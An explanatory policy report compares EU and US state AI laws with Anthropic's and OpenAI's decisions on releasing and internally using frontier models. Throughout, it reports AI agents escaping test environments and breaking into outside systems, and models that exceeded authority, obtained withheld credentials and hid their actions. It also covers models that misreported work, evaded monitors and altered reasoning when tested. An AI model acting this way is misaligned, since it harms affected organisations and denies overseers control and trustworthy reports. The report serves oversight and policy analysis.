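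The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. An event in which nobody has yet been hurt counts if a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the break-in would probably not count. Even if the agent did deceive its developer, the developer would have to judge whether the catastrophic risk had materially risen.

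The state laws don't specify a response to lesser signs, such as an odd log entry. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a training run may not know whether the log entry points to one. SB 53 also protects employees whose work includes assessing such risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities with reasonable cause. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

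Europe's Code covers more, requiring signatories to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the AI Act required.

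### Does the AI Act apply to a model under test?

A larger dispute followed that summer, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

By 1 August, the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. One subject was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg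 reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two exemptions could prevent the Commission from acting. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them, but not AI that speeds up the development of commercial products. A company testing a future product would struggle to call its purpose solely scientific, so the case for exemption depends mainly on Article 2(8). That provision excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a product is placed on the market or put into service.

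Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces these remarks. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation centered on when something enters the market, and that it is unclear how its powers apply before then.

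The argument that the developer broke the law concerns its risk management more than the test itself. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that this duty applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. If so, a developer that let an agent reach the internet may have broken the law by underestimating what the agent could do or by containing it badly, even though running the test was legal.

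The Commission's case may depend on which model was under test. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If an earlier version was on the market, the provider already had duties for that model, and a test of the next version could fall under them. The Commission has less to rely on if the model is entirely new, because the provider has not yet placed any version of it on the market. An escape also does not prove that the risk assessment was poor, since a careful developer can be unlucky. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a provider to plead that it did not want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining the precautions would mean applying a standard of reasonable care after the event.

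An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." If a model escapes and affects the EU market, however, the Act becomes enforceable. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official's approach is hard to reconcile with a duty that begins at pre-training, because a developer could neglect the duty for months without consequence as long as nothing escaped. The developer alone would decide how securely to isolate a dangerous test, and the AI Office would review that decision only if the isolation failed.

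### Powers and fines

The AI Office has the strongest powers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can access models, run independent evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the market. The power to recall does little about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can simply report that it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators should spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed a problem.

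Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The American penalties are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company's reputation more than its finances. Still, the fine would give a developer little financial reason to delay a release if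 it expected a month's delay to cost tens of millions of dollars. Neither state law lets officials stop a release because they consider the model unsafe.

### The four decisions under each law

The table below classifies what the texts require. A developer can take more care than they require or fail to meet the requirements, as with the missing RubyGems report.

| Decision | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AIREA (proposed) |
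|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which capabilities to research | Left open, though the Code settles some of the dangers to assess once training begins | Left open, though the laws define which catastrophic risks count | Left open |
| Reading test results | Standard: the developer defines risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable | Standard: the developer sets its own thresholds and must then follow its framework | Standard, with government access to the model for evaluation |
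| Internal deployment | Standard, if the Act applies to the model before release | Standard: the framework must cover internal use, but "extensively" is undefined | Left open in practice, because the ban covers only release outside the company |
| Responding to early warning signs | Rule for reporting serious incidents; standard for reassessing the risk | Rule for reporting critical safety incidents; response to lesser signs left open | Left open |

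## Company records: deciding on release when test results are unclear

European laws and American state laws mostly let a developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic and OpenAI explain some of these decisions in system cards, policy documents and statements to the press. These explanations show how staff decide whether to release a model when test results are unclear.

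### Why tests leave doubt

Testers cannot safely let a novice try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they rely on proxy tasks, such as drafting a plan for obtaining a pathogen. A proxy can overstate the danger if someone who writes a good plan would later fail in the laboratory, or understate it if the test lasts two days and a real attacker would have months to work with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview lists hands-on laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of obtaining materials among the factors that separate a test result from real-world risk.

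Trials with human participants resemble the real danger more closely, but they take a long time and usually involve few people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists only one such trial, which Anthropic ran with groups of 8 to 10. In a group that small, one unusually skilled participant can noticeably change the average. For chemical weapons, Anthropic had two experts test Mythos Preview.

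Competent testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model kept within its authorised tasks better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For instance, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers.

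Both findings may be right, because everyday programming and a simulated opportunity to attack bring out different behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, rejects broad claims about alignment based on everyday tasks, whether from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's staff still had to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

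Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Good test results may therefore overstate a model's safety. Bad results are also less certain, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found Astra's attacks concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

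Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the scores were little use for measuring its limits. Anthropic then relied more on performance trends and on reports from staff who had used the model. It called the trends "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the reports "inherently subjective".

### The same test, two decisions

Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of safe ones. Holding a model back causes a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of 10*p*, so a developer should hold it back when *p* is above 10 per cent.

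Two teams apply this rule to the same model, and the test finds nothing wrong. Before the test, one team put the chance of danger at 20 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. The table uses 1,000 hypothetical similar models to show what chance each team should assign after the test.

| | Team that began at 20% | Team that began at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 200 | 300 |
| Dangerous models that the test misses | 60 | 90 |
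| Safe models that the test clears | 640 | 560 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 60 of 700, or 8.6% | 90 of 650, or 13.8% |
| Decision | Release | Hold |

The two teams use the same test and rule and make no arithmetic errors, but they decide differently because they started with different estimates.

With this test, a team that initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous above about 23 per cent will hold it back even after a clean result, and a team that puts the chance below about 3 per cent will release it even after a bad one. The result changes the decision only for teams in between. Better tests reduce the problem. If the test caught 90 per cent of dangerous models, the team that began at 30 per cent would lower its estimate to 5.1 per cent after a clean result and would release the model too.

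A team's first estimate may come from earlier models, odd behaviour during training or outside experts. It may also come from what the team wants to be true. Staff with a launch in three weeks have a reason to start with a low estimate, and a company's culture could strengthen or weaken that temptation. A regulator could remove the disagreement by prescribing a starting estimate for everyone, but it would have to make the same guess, probably with less information.

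### What companies leave unpublished

Most of the evidence on the four decisions below comes from the companies that made them. A company explaining its own decision can leave out an awkward reason, such as the cost of a safeguard or a rival's launch date. A published argument may be sound even if it wasn't what persuaded the executives.

Decisions that companies never publish are a bigger problem. A manager may talk a tester out of a concern, or executives may release a model after a close argument. If companies publicise their caution more readily than their risky decisions, their records will make them look more careful than they are. In three of the four cases here, a company was more cautious than its published rules clearly required. These cases show that companies sometimes choose caution, but not how often they do.

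Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in company records. OpenAI confirmed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. But journalists and reviewers cannot find every decision a company keeps private.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards as a precaution

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Most of the company's models needed only ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 safeguards made a model harder to misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its weights harder to steal. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, making or using such weapons.

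From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required staff to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If they could not, the model needed the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic began preparing before it had test results for Claude Opus 4. After its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed some improvement on proxy tasks related to biological weapons, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to need practice in improving them.

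The main published figures come from the trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the model's system card, gives these results:

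- The group without Claude scored 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 points.
- The group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points.
- Opus 4 therefore raised scores by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8.
- A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised scores by a factor of 1.70.

The group with Opus 4 would have reached the limit with a score of 70 per cent, only 7 points more than it got. The margin of error for each group was almost twice that. True scores of 38 and 50 per cent would give a factor of about 1.3, while 12 and 76 per cent would give about 6.3. Neither extreme is likely, but the trial could not show whether the true factor was above or below 2.8.

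Anthropic also had less formal evidence. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. The model also did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses.

Anthropic considered the trial result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe bioweapon risk but had not ruled it out.

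Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4, at 1.70, did not approach the threshold. A model therefore stopped being "sufficiently far" from the threshold somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, but staff could not tell where from that phrase alone.

Because Anthropic had prepared early, it could release Opus 4 with safeguards in place. The safeguards required somewhat more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests, but Anthropic could still sell access to the model. A precaution with drawbacks this minor is worth taking even if the chance of danger is small. A company that had prepared nothing would have had to delay its launch or go ahead without the safeguards.

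Critics questioned the evidence more than the decision. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, another online review, points out that a fivefold improvement on 25 per cent would be 125 per cent, which is impossible. The same review includes a reply that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" but that testers also measure the danger in other ways.

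Because scores were capped at 100 per cent, no model could have reached the 2.8 limit, however dangerous it was, if the group without Claude had scored above about 36 per cent. A true score of 36 per cent was within the trial's margin of error. Anthropic's judgment was therefore safer in this case than a strict 2.8 rule, under which staff could have cleared a dangerous model because the group without Claude did well.

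### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Its procedure for changing the policy does not require agreement from anyone outside the company's governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic had concluded from experience that listing the exact controls for future models was "overly rigid". In 2024, it had already stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to keep approving them. Version 3.0 of its policy no longer ties future thresholds to safety levels. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, without prescribing how.

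Anthropic does not promise to meet all these recommendations on its own, but it does promise to delay development and release as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it leads the industry in building a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until it can match those arguments. In both situations it must judge what its rivals are doing, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

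Version 3.0 has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- helping better-equipped groups to make new ones, with potential for catastrophes far worse than COVID-19;
- having the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, for instance inside an AI company;
- automating research, which Anthropic defined for now as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

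Within six weeks, Anthropic had trouble applying the wording on new weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" the groups in question. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already met that standard, because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic interpreted the threshold as requiring a much larger effect, like giving a group continuous access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the text.

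Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, rewords the threshold. A model now crosses it if the model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. That is harder to meet than "significantly help", but the threshold is now easier to meet in another respect, because the possible catastrophe need only be comparable to COVID-19.

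Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers' effective computing power, which includes gains from better methods, grows 81-fold in a year when it would normally have grown ninefold. These definitions are more precise, but the company still has to judge what caused the speed-up.

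A company that can interpret its own rule and then rewrite it has an obvious conflict of interest. Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff, though this does not prove that one influenced the other. Anthropic had already faced complaints about changing its commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared around the launch of Opus 4.

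Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its interpretation. If "significantly help" covered any gain in productivity, the threshold would apply to so many models that it would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. A court might well have interpreted the phrase the same way, but Anthropic was deciding about its own product. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

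### Claude Mythos Preview: holding back without having to

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Working without human direction in tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. Defenders can use this ability to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break into systems.

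Anthropic's policy required it to explain how such a capable model changed the conclusions of its latest risk report, but not to hold the model back. None of the four thresholds concerned cyberattacks, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It nevertheless gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. In a footnote, Anthropic says that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had already reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

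A law that only required Anthropic to follow this policy would therefore have allowed it to sell Mythos Preview to anyone. Anthropic's choice not to do so is strong evidence that judgment inside a company can add safety beyond its written rules, although a less careful company could have used the same freedom to release the model.

OpenAI made a different choice five months later, releasing GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards even though the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. The contrast could reflect different cultures, but it could also have arisen because OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks, because the two models differed in ability, or because safeguards and defences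 had improved in the meantime.

Anthropic supplied much of the criticism of its own assessment. It admitted that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgment. Late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It was not confident that it had found all such problems.

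The assessment of automated research is the most open to challenge. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, which might have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the improvement to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". This doubt did not lead Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed in 2026, although doubt about Opus 4 had been enough to trigger stronger safeguards in 2025.

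The change in policy partly explains the difference. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. But it still applied strong classifiers to Mythos Preview when it found it hard to be confident whether the model could help novices make known biological weapons. A company may find it easier to act on doubt when the safeguard is ready and affordable. Those classifiers already existed, whereas the policy's recommendations for automated research include protecting models against the best-resourced states.

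### GPT-6.1 Astra: persistence and permission

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and how it reported the actions it had taken. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back for further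 directions.

Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Suppose a customer asks an agent to repair a program and the usual method fails. A persistent agent tries another method, as the customer wants. If it then meets a locked database, the same persistence may lead it to look for a way around the lock. Training it to stop and ask more often would make it safer but less useful for long tasks. A company has to decide how many unnecessary interruptions it will accept to prevent one unauthorised action.

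OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the rewrite in August, along with new monitoring that added about 20 per cent to the company's computing costs. The framework's High and Critical thresholds describe a model's abilities, whereas GPT-6.1's problem was how it tended to use them.

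Jain's comparison with the predecessor helps explain the decision, but it sets a relative standard. A developer that never releases a worse-behaved model can keep its products from getting worse, but it can't conclude that they are safe, because the earlier model may have been dangerous too. The AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks the same day OpenAI shelved the successor.

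Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right but considers it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI made the decision itself. A developer gains financially from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to OpenAI's record, including that it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, its competitors may not.

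Jackson doubts that OpenAI made the decision to attract attention by exaggerating danger, as some people suspect AI companies do. Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to concerns about model safety and that OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer event. The decision is more convincing evidence of real concern because it risked hurting the company. But OpenAI also had reasons to appear careful. Its agents had caused several incidents that year, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jain's statement is not enough to establish how much each consideration mattered.

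OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and use it for later versions while it worked on the failings. In November, it described safeguards for each stage of development and use: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A test that every model had to pass would make it harder for executives to overlook a bad result when a launch is close. However, OpenAI could relax such a test, and competitors that did not adopt it could release sooner.

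A law could remove that advantage by requiring every developer to hold back a model that behaves worse than its predecessor. Lawmakers would then have to decide what counts as worse. A new model might exceed its authority slightly more often but do less damage each time, or do worse on two tests and better on ten others.

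## Company records: using unreleased models inside the company

A developer that holds a model back from release can still let its own staff use it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its top model, Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

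Even models that reach the public may spend a long time inside the company first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. They expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a research tool than as a product, and because a release shows competitors what is possible.

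### How internal use differs from release

Staff may work with fewer safeguards than customers do. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards can make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to work without them. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to fix safety problems in internal models, because those problems don't drive customers away. They acknowledge that much of this is speculation, since companies publish little about their internal systems.

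A later disclosure gives their argument some support. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are not quite the same as staff, but their chats also took place outside the public product.

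Internal models can also have broader access. A customer's coding agent usually works on the customer's files, whereas a developer's agent may work on the code that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read, write and execute. An agent with all three could study the company's training code, write a change and add it to the shared code without anyone checking it. Each permission makes the agent more useful, but a mistake or sabotage could then affect later models too.

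A release date forces people to finish their tests, write a system card and get approval, but internal use has no such deadline. One team may start using a model on Monday and three more by Friday, without anyone deciding that the whole company should use it. A company that reviews models only before release would never review one like Model 2.

After a release, thousands of outsiders try the model and complain publicly when it misbehaves. When a company uses an unreleased model internally, only the company can see what happens, and it may not answer questions about it. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

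Existing laws leave most of the details of internal use to the developer, which has to decide:

- who gets access, from a few testers to the whole company;
- which tasks they may give the model, such as fixing software faults or designing the next training run;
- what permissions the model has, including access to the internet, shared code and computing power;
- which tests it must pass first, and who judges the results;
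- what would make the company restrict or end its use.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could go straight into coding tools that let a model run commands with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company kept its first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

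The purpose was to check whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. Anthropic lists the following:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour in many situations, along with tests of a version altered to suppress its awareness of being tested;
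- tests of its ability to evade safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on dangerous-capability evaluations;
- measurements of how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down;
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents;
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

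The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious instruction hidden from them instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes invented steps in its work or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

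The team combined its findings into a recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. They used it for research, model training and security work, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that the model had no permission to manage access controls, but could attempt most of the harmful actions the company worried about.

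The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal material on a public web page against the user's wishes. It also obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. In rare cases, it tried to hide what it had done.

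Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable methods to finish its tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The company changed the training several times in response and saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. It judged that the risk had been manageable but conceded that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

### Why the review missed it

Anthropic gives three reasons. The worst incidents tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated audit could not imitate well. Restricting access to a small group limited the variety of tasks people tried. Testers also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on blatant failures.

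Rare behaviour is also hard to find in a small test. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. If testers try 2,300 tasks, the number of sessions in Anthropic's standard behavioural audit, they have only about a 21 per cent chance of seeing it. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance. If staff then gave the model 100,000 tasks a day, they could expect ten such incidents on the first day.

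Testers can improve on these odds by choosing situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but they need to know which situations those are. Anthropic had some clues from training, where in about 0.05 per cent of episodes the model tried, usually without success, to get around network restrictions and download data that would make its task easier. The company was concerned but could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real work.

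### What a compulsory review would have changed

A law requiring a 24-hour review would have made no difference to Anthropic in February, because the company held one anyway. At a less careful company, such a law could stop staff from using a model before anyone had checked whether it would readily steal its own weights. A named person would also have to approve internal use, and there would be a record that an inspector could read later.

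Complying with the law would not have revealed the behaviour that Anthropic missed. Any developer could also comply by running weak tests for 24 hours. A longer review might help, but two weeks of testing by the same small group would still miss much of what hundreds of employees do with a model. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

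Since real use revealed the problems, a better rule might require companies to expand that use gradually. A company could start by giving fifty employees a model that cannot change shared code, then add people and permissions as evidence accumulated. This would reduce the damage from an early surprise, but it would also slow research and the discovery of rare faults.

Gradual expansion works only if the company monitors what the model does. Anthropic's monitoring found many of the Mythos Preview incidents but did not cover everything. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, lists an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to stop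 employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Lawmakers could require in advance that monitoring be complete, and inspectors could check for gaps.

A rule for what should happen after an incident is much harder to write. Suppose a manager learns in March 2026 that Mythos Preview has shut down other people's evaluations. The model saves staff a lot of time, such incidents are rare, and a new version may fix the problem within days. The manager could withdraw the model, limit its permissions or carry on. A law could require withdrawal after a set number of incidents, but unless it also ranked them by seriousness, a harmless mistake would count as much as an attempt to hide something. Someone at the company would have to rank each new incident.

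### When does an internal model need a risk report?

Anthropic's public risk reports cover some internal models under its policy, but the company decides which ones. Version 3.0 of the policy covered internal models "when we determine" that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this included any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. After determining that a model qualified, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of how it changed the company's risk analysis.

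Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) together with version 3.0 on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Readers therefore could not use it to judge the risk from the strongest model Anthropic was using that day.

People publicly debated whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been worried enough about the model to arrange its first review of this kind, which suggests that it already suspected a higher risk. But suspecting a risk is different from determining that it exists, and the review had just recommended going ahead. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could also have waited another day before giving staff access.

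Anthropic gave a partial answer in April, when it wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk at the time it first deployed the early versions. If so, it could hardly have made the determination on 24 February. This defence also exposes a weakness in the clause, which lets a company wait longer to report on a model it knows less about.

Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the company met the 30-day deadline only if it made its determination after 8 March, or never made one. The policy set no date by which Anthropic had to make that determination.

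The post's author thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic broke this commitment. In its April analysis, Anthropic described the risk of harmful actions by the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model might have qualified if "significant" refers to the size of the increase, but probably not if it refers to the total risk. It was also unclear whether staff were using the model for "fully autonomous research". The author complains that Anthropic never said plainly in its April documents whether the model met the test.

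The post makes a stronger accusation about outside partners' access to the model. Some had used it for several weeks before the April announcement, and the author thinks this counted as public deployment, which required a discussion without the 30-day allowance. A commenter replied that "public" more naturally means open to members of the public. Another was impatient with this defence and wanted Anthropic to stop making ambiguous commitments.

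Anthropic has since changed the clause, but the dispute remains. Under version 3.4, in force since July, a risk report describes the models in use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If this wording had applied in February, Anthropic could have chosen an earlier date and left out Mythos Preview without making any determination. The clause now covers an internal model only if it raises the risk of serious misalignment or of automated AI research, so a greater danger from chemical or biological weapons is no longer enough on its own. The policy still sets no deadline for making the determination.

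The clause still has some value. Anthropic's August report discussed Model 2, which the public might otherwise never have heard of. The company admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios reported that it also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In later risk reports, the company must also consider whether its past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

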